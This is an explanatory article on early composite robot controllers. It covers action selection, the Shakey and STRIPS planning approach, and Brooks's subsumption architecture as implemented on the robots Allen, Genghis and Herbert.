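# Subsumption architectures, blackboard systems and action selection: early agents built from competing modules

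## The problem: choosing what to do with many goals and no planner

A composite agent is a robot or program that acts as one body but consists of parts, each with its own inputs and tendencies to act. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics built many such agents between the 1970s and the 1990s. One part of a robot might turn it away from walls while another drives it toward a doorway, and no part plans what the whole robot will do. The best-known design is the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 1986. Others include blackboard systems, in which specialist programs read and write one shared memory, and models of animal drives such as hunger and thirst. Each design needs a way to decide which part controls the body at a given moment.

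Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, illustrates the problem with a zebra on the African savannah. The zebra is short of food and water, so it has reason both to graze and to head for the water hole. It can also see a predator nearby, and may avoid being noticed by standing still. It cannot do all three at once. Tyrrell calls choosing the most appropriate action at each moment "action selection", and distinguishes it from perception (working out what is around the animal) and motor control (moving the muscles once the animal has chosen). Over a whole day, the zebra must also divide its time between these actions, because it will starve if it only hides.

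The needs differ in kind as well as in strength. Hunger comes back every day and can usually wait a few minutes. Escaping a lion cannot wait, and nothing inside the zebra's body signals that one is near. A cliff edge calls for no particular action and only rules some out, such as walking forward. Tyrrell concludes that a mechanism built on one simple assumption, such as that every need works like hunger, will not handle them all.

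### Sense, plan, act

The standard robot design before the mid-1980s, called sense-plan-act, had no such competition. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes its three systems. A sensing system turns raw sensor readings into a model of the world, a planning system uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows only in that direction. Carrying out a plan was much like running a computer program, and researchers considered it the easy part, so they put nearly all their effort into planning and world models.

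The usual example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large computer that did its computing. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's reports, calls the world model the heart of the software. For one set of experiments, the model began with 170 logical statements covering the positions of rooms, doorways and boxes, which doorways were clear, and the camera's settings. The researchers also simplified the robot's surroundings to suit its vision system. They painted the boxes and wedges a uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and lit the rooms so evenly that shadows almost vanished.

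*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, arrived at a plan. STRIPS described each action by the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements the action makes true, and the statements it deletes from the model of the world. Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS first tries to prove from the model that the goal already holds, and fails. It then looks for an action whose effects would let the proof succeed, and finds "push the box through the door into room 1". That action requires the robot to be in room 2 with the box, so STRIPS makes this a new goal. It finds that "go through the door into room 2" would achieve the new goal, and the conditions for that action already hold. The plan is therefore to go through the door and push the box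 back.

A second program, PLANEX, supervised the plan and checked at each step which part of it still applied. In one experiment the robot was crossing a second room to reach a third when it found a box in front of the connecting door. PLANEX found another version of the same general plan that still worked, and sent the robot through a fourth room instead. Shakey's execution was therefore somewhat less blind than the common picture of sense-plan-act suggests.

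Planning was slow, though. Fikes and colleagues timed STRIPS on a series of box-pushing problems, and it took about three minutes to produce a four-step plan and fourteen minutes for a seven-step one. Both figures include a minute or more for converting the plan into the general form that PLANEX needed. When STRIPS could reuse pieces of earlier plans, the fourteen-minute problem took less than five minutes. These times were partly due to the computers of the day, but also to the number of possibilities a planner has to search, which tends to grow steeply as plans get longer.

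The other trouble was that the world changed while the robot planned. The Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying vehicle that went through a similar cycle, had this problem outdoors. Moravec (1980) reports in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* that the program needed 10 to 15 minutes for each short lurch, a speed of three to five metres an hour. In bright sun, the shadows moved by as much as half a metre between lurches. The program tracked sharp edges like theirs to work out its own position, so the moving shadows added to errors that were already building up. Eventually the map showed the same obstacles in two places and a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to wipe the map, and the Cart then drove into a cardboard icosahedron. Most of the delay came from processing images, not planning a route, so the Cart is better evidence against building a detailed model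 before every move than against planning itself.

Gat describes a related failure, in which one step of a plan has a different result from the one the planner assumed, but the robot carries out the later steps anyway. When this happened, a researcher would chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

Shakey would not have faced the zebra's problem of choosing between competing goals, even with a fast computer and a world that didn't change. A person typed one task at a time on a teletype, and the robot carried it out. Shakey had no need like hunger to weigh against the job of moving boxes.

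### Earlier models of competing modules

The idea of many modules with no planner is older than the robots. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a pattern-recognition machine made of "demons" that work in parallel. Each demon measures how well the input fits one pattern, such as a letter, and signals the strength of the match, and a final demon picks the strongest signal. Selfridge argued, partly on practical grounds, that nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, had meanwhile developed models of competing instincts. Konrad Lorenz modeled them as a hydraulic system and Niko Tinbergen as a hierarchy. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), published the same year as Brooks's first paper on subsumption, presents the mind as a great many simple agents, none of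 them intelligent alone. In one example, a child is playing with blocks, and an agent for building conflicts with an agent for wrecking. The longer the two stay deadlocked, the weaker play becomes against rivals such as eating and sleeping. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, count the book among the works that, together with Brooks's robots, moved artificial intelligence toward distributed systems.

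### Behaviours, drives and ways to settle a conflict

In this literature, a "behaviour" is often a part of the controller that links sensing to action for one task, such as avoiding obstacles, as well as something an observer sees. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) contrasts these units with the modules of the older design. A robot with only an obstacle-avoiding behaviour can already avoid obstacles, whereas a planner or a vision routine does nothing visible until an engineer connects it to the rest of the system. Engineers improve Brooks's kind of system by adding behaviours rather than by making existing modules better, as they would in the older design.

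Two behaviours will eventually call for incompatible movements. Arbitration gives one of them control, so the zebra drinks and does not graze. Command fusion combines what several behaviours call for into one action, so the zebra might walk toward the water along a line that also takes it away from the lion. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007), in *Modelling natural action selection*, give the example of a predator that stalks two birds by heading between them. That path may not be the best way to catch either bird, but it can be the best choice when one of them might fly off. Fusion does not suit every conflict, because there is no sensible average of drinking and standing still. A single robot can use both methods. The controller of Allen, Brooks's first subsumption robot, added a random heading to a push away from obstacles (fusion), and the sum then replaced the simpler command to avoid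 obstacles (arbitration).

A drive is an internal variable that grows with a need and pushes the agent toward actions that meet it. Tyrrell describes it as an intervening variable, because many stimuli feed into one quantity that makes a whole family of actions more likely as it rises. Rising hunger, for example, makes an animal more likely to search for food, approach it and eat it. In the simplest drive model, the agent acts on its strongest drive. If the zebra has a thirst of 0.8 and a hunger of 0.6, it drinks; once its thirst falls to 0.5, it grazes.

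Tyrrell uses "drive" more broadly than the strict definition allows, to mean the total motivation for any kind of activity, so the sight of a lion can produce a drive to escape even though no need has been building up. This usefully puts hunger and danger on one scale. But the theory by itself doesn't specify how to combine an empty stomach and the sight of grass into a single number, and it provides little guidance on which action to take once feeding has been chosen.

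### Three meanings of "no centre"

People often describe these agents as having no centre, by which they may mean that the agents lack a central planner, a central world model or a central selector. A central planner works out a sequence of actions in advance. A central world model is a single description of the agent's surroundings to which all the sensors contribute. A central selector is a single mechanism that decides which module acts.

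A system can do without a planner, a central selector or a central world model and still have one of the others. The simplest drive model has no planner and needs no map, but the comparison that finds the strongest drive is a central selector. Pandemonium's final demon is one too. A blackboard system keeps a shared memory, which is at least similar to a central world model. The subsumption architecture does without all three, or nearly so. As Prescott and colleagues describe it, no module within a layer is in charge of the others, and no central model collects the sensor data. Gat points out, however, that Brooks's 1986 paper allowed for some traditional decomposition inside each layer, and that the real break with sense-plan-act came when Brooks rejected plans and symbolic representations.

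The case against a central world model rests on Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, so a robot that senses it often enough has no stored description to go stale. The weak point is sensing, because an ultrasonic sensor can miss a wall when the sound glances off it at an angle. A robot without memory may then drive into a wall that it detected a moment earlier. Gat thinks a robot might do well to remember the wall, which takes some stored state, though much less than Shakey's 170 statements.

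An agent without a central selector still needs a way to settle conflicts between its modules. Otherwise, as Tyrrell notes, the body would receive incompatible commands at once and the result would be chaos. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) describes three ways to settle these conflicts. In the subsumption architecture, the designer ranks the layers beforehand, and higher layers can override lower ones. In a network of mutual inhibition, each module inhibits all the others. A module with a small lead weakens its rivals, which then inhibit it less, so its lead grows until it has control. A central switch receives a signal from every module and sends one back to each to release it or hold it in check.

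The last two differ in how many connections they need. With *n* modules, mutual inhibition takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections and a central switch takes 2*n*. Both need six for the zebra's three options, but with ten modules mutual inhibition needs 90 and a central switch needs 20. An eleventh module adds 20 connections to the network but only two to the switch. The arithmetic is correct, though Redgrave and colleagues had a reason to stress it, because they were arguing that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, work as a central switch. Prescott, Bryson and Seth, however, allow that an animal might flip from one pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable switch inside it.

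### Fixed ranks and growing needs

In the subsumption architecture, the wiring fixes each layer's priority, which does not rise with need, so a layer has no drive in the strict sense. A zebra controlled this way might have a drinking layer above a grazing layer, with drinking switched on whenever thirst passes some low mark. If it were starving and very slightly thirsty, it would leave good grass and walk to the water hole, because no amount of hunger could raise grazing above drinking. A comparison of drives would have kept it eating. The designer could add special wiring for each such case, but Redgrave and colleagues observe that a suitable order of priority becomes harder to find as the control system grows more complex.

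For this reason the designs are evidence on different questions. Brooks's robots were physical machines, so their record bears directly on whether an agent can manage without a planner or a world model in real rooms with unreliable sensors. It is much weaker evidence on whether competing needs can produce sensible behavior, because fixed ranks don't let one need outgrow another. Drive models address that question, but researchers could test them properly only in simulation. According to Tyrrell, a typical research robot in 1993 could do little more than move around a flat and fairly uncluttered floor, so it had too few things to choose between. Tyrrell also grants that robot builders had the advantage of knowing from daily experience that perception is error-prone and that actions sometimes fail, both of which a simulation can easily leave out.

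## How the subsumption architecture works

In 1984 Rodney Brooks was working on how a robot could allow for errors in its own movements when it updated a map. That December he stayed with his in-laws in Thailand, where he had little to do but watch insects. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), he reasoned that a brain of perhaps 100,000 neurons couldn't do the mathematics he wanted his robots to do. Yet the insects hunted, ate and dodged his slaps, so their brains had to be organised differently. Back at MIT he built a robot to try a different organisation, and named it Allen after the AI researcher Allen Newell.

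*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes Allen's controller. Brooks later recalled that both reviewers advised the journal against publishing the paper, and that the editor, George Bekey, published it anyway. It begins with four requirements for the control system of a mobile robot:

- Multiple goals. A robot inspecting a railway should get off the track when it hears a train, even if it has only ten ties left to inspect, and it must keep its balance while doing so.
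- Multiple sensors. Every sensor makes errors, and two sensors that measure the same thing will often disagree. The robot has to act anyway.
- Robustness. The robot should cope when some sensors fail, and still do something sensible when its surroundings change drastically. Ideally it should also keep working when parts of its processors are faulty.
- Extensibility. New sensors and abilities need extra processing power, because otherwise they slow down the abilities the robot already has.

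Brooks also refused to adapt the laboratory to Allen, whereas Shakey's builders had used painted boxes and uniform lighting to help their robot.

### Levels of competence

Brooks divided the controller by what an observer would see the robot do, and not by internal functions such as sensing and planning. He defined a series of "levels of competence", each an informal description of how the robot should behave in any environment it will meet:

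- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, whether they move or not.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by spotting distant places that look reachable and heading for them.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes from place to place.
- Level 4: notice changes in the parts of the environment that normally stay the same.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
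- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world in some desirable way.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust the plans accordingly.

Each level includes the ones below it, since a robot that explores must still not hit anything. Allen reached a partial version of level 2. Brooks had not yet turned against maps and plans in 1986, as the upper half of the list shows. The paper calls map making "of crucial importance" for a useful robot.

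A layer is the group of modules that gives the robot its next level of competence. The designer builds layer 0 first, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. Layer 1 can then read the signals passing between layer 0's modules and replace some of those signals with its own. Layer 0 keeps running throughout and contains no reference to layer 1.

Brooks argued that this arrangement meets all four requirements. Different layers can pursue different goals at the same time, so the robot need not commit early to one. It need not reconcile its sensor readings into a single picture of the world, because each layer uses whichever readings suit its task. A higher layer can override a lower one only by sending it a signal, so the lower layer still controls the robot if the higher one fails to produce a result in time. And each new layer can have its own processor. Brooks based these arguments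 on the design, though. He reports no run in which he disabled part of Allen to see what the rest would do, and one Lisp machine, a computer built for the programming language Lisp, simulated all of Allen's processors.

### Modules, wires and lost messages

Each module is a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks added variables in which a module can store data, such as the direction and strength of a force. In each state, the module does one of four things: it sends a message, changes a variable, tests a condition to choose between two next states, or waits until a message arrives or a set time runs out. None of Allen's modules needed more than sixteen states.

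Avoid, the module that steers a wandering robot around obstacles, has four states. It starts in a state named NIL and waits there until it has received both a heading and a force, which represents the combined push of nearby obstacles. It then adds the two together and stores the result. Next it tests whether the result is large enough to be worth acting on, and sends a movement command if it is. In either case, it then returns to NIL.

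Modules have no shared memory and communicate only by sending messages along fixed wires. Each input line has a buffer that holds a single message. When a new message arrives, it replaces the old one, even if the module has not yet read it. The sender gets no acknowledgement, and Brooks says that messages get lost "quite often". Losing a report on the robot's surroundings does little harm, because a fresher one will soon follow. Every module also has a reset line, and a signal on it returns the module to the NIL state from any other state.

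One module can interfere with another in two further ways:

- Inhibition acts on an output. A wire from one module ends at an output line of another, and any signal on the wire blocks that line for a preset time. Messages sent on the line during that time are lost, not delayed.
- Suppression acts on an input. A signal on the suppressing wire blocks the usual messages to that input for a preset time, and also takes their place. The receiving module treats the substitute exactly as if it had come from the usual source.

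For example, if Avoid suppresses another module's commands to the motors, the motors carry out Avoid's command instead. If Avoid only inhibited those commands, the motors would receive nothing.

The 1986 paper says that when several suppressing wires end at one input, they are "essentially OR-ed together", which leaves unclear what happens when two of them carry different commands at once. *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system* (2013) points out that these state machines have no exact formal specification.

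### Layer 0: keeping clear of obstacles

Allen had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing an echo. The Sonar module discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map giving the direction and distance of each obstacle around the robot. This map is much more limited than Shakey's world model, since it covers only what the sensors have just detected and a new one soon replaces it. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), an earlier version of the paper that includes the complete code, the module produces a map once a second.

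Feelforce treats every obstacle on the map as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. If obstacle *i* is at distance *d*ᵢ and **u**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing toward it, the total force is, apart from a scale factor,

**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

If a wall is 1 metre to the robot's left and a chair is 2 metres ahead, the wall pushes the robot right with a strength of 1 and the chair pushes it backward with a strength of 1/4. The total force points right and about 14 degrees backward. The 1985 version used the fifth power of distance, which cuts the chair's push to 1/32 and the backward angle to less than 2 degrees. With that rule, the robot responds almost entirely to whatever is closest.

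Runaway compares the total force with a threshold and, if the force is higher, sends Turn a command to move the robot in the direction of the push. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and then passes the command to Forward, which drives the robot straight ahead. Turn ignores further commands until the movement is over. Forward then sends its reading of how far the wheels have turned to Turn's reset line, which makes Turn ready for the next command.

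The robot ignores new commands while it is moving, so Collide stops it by checking the map for anything directly ahead and sending Forward a halt signal when it finds something. Collide has no information about whether the robot is moving, but the signal has no effect if the robot is standing still.

Because Collide can stop the robot, Runaway does not have to be accurate. Brooks found that the two together worked with very roughly calibrated sonars and with a wide range of force rules.

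### Layer 1: wandering

Layer 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces a random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats that heading as an attractive force and adds it to the repulsive force from obstacles, which it takes directly from Feelforce. The resulting heading is usually close to Wander's, but turned away from obstacles. Avoid sends this heading to Turn, where it suppresses any command from Runaway.

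The architecture gets its name from this step, in which the newer module, Avoid, both overrules the older one, Runaway, and takes on its job. Avoid uses the same force that Runaway uses, so its command already takes the obstacles into account. Runaway still operates whenever Avoid is not sending commands.

How often Runaway gets a command through depends on how long the suppression lasts. In the 1985 code, each command from Avoid blocks Runaway's commands for 1.5 seconds. The sample wire in the 1986 paper has 20.0 in the same place. If that means seconds, Runaway would hardly ever get a command through while the robot was wandering, since Wander triggers a new command from Avoid about every ten seconds. That doesn't fit Brooks's report that the real robot often overshot a little and ended up close enough to an obstacle for Runaway to react.

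By 1990, according to Brooks, suppression and inhibition lasted only two clock ticks instead of the earlier long periods. At the clock rate most of the robots used, that is 0.08 seconds. A module must therefore send messages continuously to keep control, and when it stops, the lower layer takes over again almost at once.

### Layer 2: heading for a distant place

Layer 2 has more modules, and most of them keep track of what the robot is doing. Status monitors Turn and Forward and signals whether the robot is busy. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook starts a search for somewhere to go. It inhibits Wander so the robot stays where it is during the search, and it resets Pathplan and Integrate, which may still hold data about an earlier goal.

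Look begins the search, rejects poor candidates, and passes an acceptable one to Pathplan as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. A module called Stereo was supposed to find the candidates by comparing images from Allen's two cameras, but Brooks had not finished it. On the real robot, a module that used the sonars to find open corridors took its place.

Integrate adds up the robot's movements since the search. It's one of the few modules for which a lost message would matter, because its total would stay wrong until the next reset. Pathplan compares this total with the goal. If the robot is not yet close enough, Pathplan sends Avoid a heading toward the goal, and this heading suppresses the random ones from Wander. Pathplan works out the direction of a single goal from the robot's estimated position, but it doesn't plan a route around obstacles. The estimate relies on the wheels alone,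 so Pathplan can't detect when a wheel slips.

Pathplan sends its headings to Avoid rather than directly to the motors. Avoid adds the same pushes to each heading as it did to Wander's, so the robot may well move in a different direction from the one Pathplan specified. As Brooks noted in 1990, the upper layer has to monitor the robot's movements to determine what the lower layers have actually done, and then send corrections.

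### One run, step by step

A short example run shows how these parts work together. It follows Brooks's wiring and the behaviour he reports, but the times, distances and forces are invented. The thresholds come from the 1985 code, in which Avoid ignores any total force below 1 and Runaway ignores any below 3.

The robot starts out wandering. Wander sends a heading, Avoid bends it slightly away from a table, and Turn and Forward carry it out. Five seconds later the robot stops. Wander's next heading is not due for another five seconds, so the robot stands idle. After three idle seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander and resets Pathplan and Integrate, and Look starts a search. The corridor finder reports 6 metres of open space straight ahead. Pathplan takes this as its goal and sends a heading straight ahead. Nothing nearby pushes the robot off course, so Avoid passes the heading on almost unchanged.

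When the robot has gone 2 metres, a person steps in front of it and stands slightly to the right of its path. Collide detects an object ahead and sends a halt signal, and Forward stops the robot. Forward also reports the distance travelled, which resets Turn and reaches Integrate through Status. The total is now 2 metres and the goal is 6, so Pathplan sends a new heading, which is still straight ahead.

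This time Avoid's output is different. Suppose the goal pulls the robot forward with a strength of 2.5, while the person pushes it backward with 1.5 and to the left with 1. The sum is 1 forward and 1 to the left, a force of about 1.4 pointing 45 degrees to the left. That is above Avoid's threshold, so Avoid sends the command. The person's push alone is about 1.8, too weak to trigger Runaway. Turn rotates the robot 45 degrees. The person is no longer directly ahead, so Collide does not interfere, and Forward drives the robot 1 metre.

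Integrate now places the robot 2.7 metres along the original line and 0.7 metres to the left of it. From there the goal is 3.4 metres away, 12 degrees to the right of the original direction, and Pathplan sends that heading. The person is off to one side, so Avoid changes the heading very little, and the robot drives to within Pathplan's accepted margin of the goal. Pathplan then stops sending headings. Once the last suppression runs out, Wander's headings get through again, unless the robot has stood idle long enough for Whenlook to start another search.

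The robot went round the person because Collide stopped it, Avoid added a sideways push, and Pathplan aimed for the goal again from the new position. No module represented the person as a person or worked out a detour. The method needs a little luck with geometry, because if the person had stood exactly in line with the goal and nothing else had been near, the pushes would have had no sideways part.

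### Stuck at a wall

Brooks describes a failure caused by such a balance. Sonar errors sometimes made the corridor finder choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove toward it until the push of the wall nearly cancelled the pull of the goal. With the numbers above, a pull of 2.5 and a push of 2 leave a force of 0.5, which is below Avoid's threshold, so Avoid sends no command. The wall's push of 2 is also too weak to trigger Runaway, so the robot sits still, facing the wall.

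Whenlook gets the robot moving again. Status reports that the robot is idle, and after a few seconds Whenlook resets Pathplan, which discards the goal, and starts a search for another corridor. Whenlook has no test for walls or impossible goals. It responds to the robot standing still, which is the right response here whatever stopped it.

In this example, the architecture recovers from an error without diagnosing it. But nothing in the wiring records that the goal was bad, so if the sonars made the same error again, the robot could choose the same spot and drive back to the wall. Brooks does not say how often this happened, or how many searches the robot usually needed to get away.

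### What Brooks ran

The first tests took place in simulation, where Brooks tried to include the errors of a real robot. Simulated sonar beams bounced off several walls and returned noisy readings, and every turn and forward movement was off by a random amount of up to 5 percent. A robot that turned 90 degrees and then drove 6 metres could stop 30 centimetres short and nearly half a metre to one side. With layers 0 and 1, the simulated robot wandered around a cluttered space without hitting anything. With layer 2, it followed two corridors in turn, went around a square obstacle on the way, and then returned to wandering. A special module supplied exact descriptions of the corridors, so the test showed that the robot could follow a goal but did not test exploration.

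The real Allen was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall. Most of its computing ran on the Lisp machine. The 1986 paper describes a radio link between the two, while *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) mentions a cable.

Allen spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. With layer 0 alone, it moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people working together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. With layer 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds in the open. With layer 2, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room. It detoured around people who walked in front of it but still reached the place it had first selected, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. It did not collide with anything, though Brooks adds that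 the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly".

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Brooks doesn't report the number of trials or how often the robot reached its goals, and he doesn't compare its controller with a different one on the same robot. The paper does show that a robot with no planner could get around real rooms while people walked through them. Brooks notes that earlier projects had repeatedly put off the problem of moving objects, whereas Allen handled it in its lowest layer.

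Allen was faster than the Stanford Cart partly because of its sensors, not just its architecture. The Cart spent most of its time processing images, while Allen was running on sonar without its vision module. Sonar readings take far less computing but give much less detail about a room. Brooks expected to need vision for anything beyond simple tasks such as avoiding obstacles.

The evidence on extensibility is mixed too. Flynn and Brooks report that they could quite easily substitute other behaviours on Allen, such as finding doors. But the rule that a finished layer needs no changes depended on that layer already having the right outputs. In the 1985 version, the motor module in layer 0 had an output showing whether it was busy, which was there only for layer 2 to use. Brooks admitted that he was "not completely happy" about this, and other researchers later objected that the layers were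 not really modular.

### Where the priorities come from

Brooks set Allen's fixed priorities by deciding where each suppressing or inhibiting wire would end and how long its effect would last, not by assigning numbers to the modules. Avoid takes precedence over Runaway because a suppressing wire runs from Avoid to the input of Turn. Pathplan takes precedence over Wander because a similar wire runs from Pathplan to the input of Avoid.

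Later accounts often reduce this to a simple ranking. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), each controller sends a command and a yes-or-no signal for whether it should have control, and the highest-ranked controller with a "yes" drives the motors. The ranking is "usually user defined". The book is right about who sets the priorities, but Allen's wiring was less uniform. Pathplan took over only the choice of heading, never the motors. As Brooks describes the 1986 wiring, nothing in the upper layers could block Collide's halt signal, so a module in the lowest layer could always stop the robot from driving forward.

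Brooks had chosen differently in the 1985 version, where layer 2 contained a module called Grabber. It took control by halting the robot and then blocking several lower modules, including Runaway, so for about two seconds the robot could not move away from anything that approached it. Another module, Straighten, blocked Collide for 2.5 seconds while the robot turned on the spot to its final direction. Brooks considered this safe because a robot that is only turning can't drive into anything. Neither module appears in the 1986 version, where Whenlook waits for the robot to become idle instead of taking control. Both versions are subsumption architectures with the same levels of competence, but they differ in when the robot can protect itself.

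The wiring responds to circumstances only when a module starts or stops sending messages. For instance, Pathplan overrides Wander only while it has a goal. This falls short of Brooks's first requirement, and the robot on the railway would need a special module and wire for the train.

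## Genghis and Herbert: robots whose parts coordinated through the world

Allen got past a person in its way although none of its modules could work out a detour. Brooks wrote of such robots in 1990 that "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from the interactions of simpler non goal-directed behaviors". Here, competent behaviour emerges when the robot does a task that no module represents as a whole. People sometimes use "emerge" only to mean that a result surprised them, but in the sense used here the designer may have foreseen all of it. Judging a case therefore means checking what each module contains and whether the robot really does the task.

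Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that Brooks's group fitted with infrared sensors, are a small example of coordination through the world. One layer of each car's controller drove it toward anything that moved, and a lower layer stopped it when something was too close in front. Together, the layers made the car follow things at a short distance, though no single module was designed to do that. Genghis, a six-legged walker, and Herbert, which collected soda cans, are harder cases.

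### Building Genghis one stage at a time

Genghis was about 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Each of its six rigid legs had one motor to swing it forward and back and another to raise and lower it. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes its controller, a network of 57 finite state machines much like Allen's. Four small onboard processors ran the network with about one kilobyte of working memory.

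Brooks added the machines in eight stages. Each stage produced a robot that worked, and none required a change to the machines already there.

| Stage | Machines added | Total | What the robot gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Holds its legs in a standing position |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walks, but takes no account of the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Raises a leg slightly when it presses too hard on something |
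| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Steps higher after a leg has hit an obstacle |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Steps higher before a front leg hits an obstacle |
| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Sags less when its body tilts steeply forward or back |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Turns toward the movement |

The robot stands using two machines per leg, each of which holds one motor at a set position. For walking, Brooks gave each leg three reflexes. One lifts the leg when a trigger message arrives, another swings it forward whenever it is raised, and the third puts it back down.

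Two more machines act on all six legs. The first, alpha balance, adds up the swing angles of the legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. If the sum is not zero, it sends every leg the same small correction. For example, if all the legs point straight out and three of them rise and swing forward by 20 degrees, the sum becomes +60, and alpha balance sends messages to move back. The forward-swing reflex suppresses those messages in the raised legs, so only the three legs on the ground respond. Each swings back by 20 degrees, which returns the sum to zero. Because their feet are pressing on the floor, this pushes the body forward, even though alpha balance contains nothing about forward travel.

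A single machine, called walk, sets the order in which the legs rise by sending out triggers on a fixed schedule. Brooks built two versions, and swapping one for the other changes the gait. One lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, which produces the alternating tripod gait seen in insects. The other lifts one leg every 0.4 seconds, working from back to front.

Brooks wrote the gait into one module, so it did not emerge. In the paper's abstract he calls the networks "completely decentralized", which is too strong. Elsewhere he describes the five machines that exist in only one copy as the robot's central control, and in the conclusion he refers to "very limited central coordination", which is a fairer description. Walking as a whole still meets the narrow definition, but only just, because the walk machine holds a timetable for lifting the legs but no instructions for swinging them,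 pushing off or putting them down.

Brooks also offered Genghis as an existence proof in a debate among biologists about how much an insect's central nervous system controls its walking. Genghis proves that a machine can walk with very little central control, but it can't prove that insects walk this way.

### Rough ground

With 32 machines, Genghis walked but pitched and rolled badly over obstacles. A leg that came down on an obstacle kept pushing until it reached its preset angle, which tilted the body. At the next stage, two more machines per leg measured the load on the lifting motor and raised the leg a little if the load was too high.

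Brooks tested this on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimetres high, and recorded the robot's tilt over 12 seconds. The standard deviation fell from 3.592 to 2.325 for pitch (front-to-back tilt) and from 0.624 to 0.451 for roll (side-to-side tilt).

The new reflex also caused trouble. When the robot pitched steeply, either its front or its rear legs carried most of the weight. The machines on those legs detected a heavy load and raised the legs slightly, so the robot sagged at that end and pitched even more, although each leg was responding as Brooks had designed it to. By the narrow definition this isn't emergence, since sagging is not a task anyone set, but it arose from interaction between simple modules, just as the useful behaviour did, and such interaction has no bias toward good results. Brooks added two machines that block the reflex when the robot pitches steeply. The figure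 for pitch then fell to 1.921, a little over half its original value, while roll stayed about the same. Brooks reports these figures for a single obstacle and doesn't give the number of runs.

Two other stages adjusted the height of each step. High steps cleared more obstacles but slowed the robot down, so Brooks kept the normal step low. If a leg met resistance as it swung forward, one machine set a higher lift for that leg's next step, after which the height returned to normal. The whiskers triggered the same change for the front legs before those legs hit anything. The whisker and force readings each changed how high a leg would rise, and the network never combined them into a single description of the obstacle.

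### Following a person

Genghis had six forward-facing infrared sensors. In the prowling stage, one machine checked them for movement, and another normally blocked the walk machine's triggers. When the sensors detected movement, the triggers got through briefly, so Genghis stood still until someone walked by and then moved forward a little.

The last machine, steer, identifies the side with more infrared activity and shortens the backward swing of the legs on that side. Those legs push less, so the robot turns toward them. With this machine added, Genghis could follow a person who walked slowly.

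Following a person is a better example of emergence than the gait. The steer machine sends the leg machines only a new angle at which to stop swinging back, and it stores no path or description of a person. The route depends on where the person walks, and each turn the robot makes changes what its sensors detect next. Brooks points out that circuits driving single legs handle most of the control, and none of the messages they receive refers to following anybody.

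### Learning to walk

In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) had Genghis learn to coordinate its legs. The task was to walk forward, and falling produced negative feedback. Each behaviour searched for the conditions in which acting was most likely to bring positive feedback and least likely to bring negative feedback.

A behaviour that swings one leg forward will probably make the robot fall if it acts while the neighbouring legs are in the air. If it acts while they are on the ground, the robot will probably stay up and may move forward. Over many attempts, the behaviour learns to act only when those legs are on the ground. The behaviours for the other legs learn their own conditions at the same time, and a gait can form although no module schedules all six legs.

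The robot learned to walk, which makes this experiment stronger evidence for emergence than the 1989 network, whose timing Brooks had set by hand. The designers still decided which movements the robot could make and what counted as success.

They had also given it six legs, which probably mattered a good deal. Genghis could lift three legs and still stand on the triangle formed by the other three, whereas a four-legged robot that lifts two has only a line to stand on. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell over. Taylor also built a physical robot but ran out of time to test the algorithm on it.

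### Herbert's hand

Unlike walking, which repeats the same few movements, fetching a can requires different movements in the right order. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes Herbert, a robot whose only goal was to collect empty soda cans and bring them back. Herbert operated in an ordinary office with people moving about. It located cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and found its way home with a compass and a set of proximity sensors. More than 40 behaviours, spread over 24 processors, controlled the robot.

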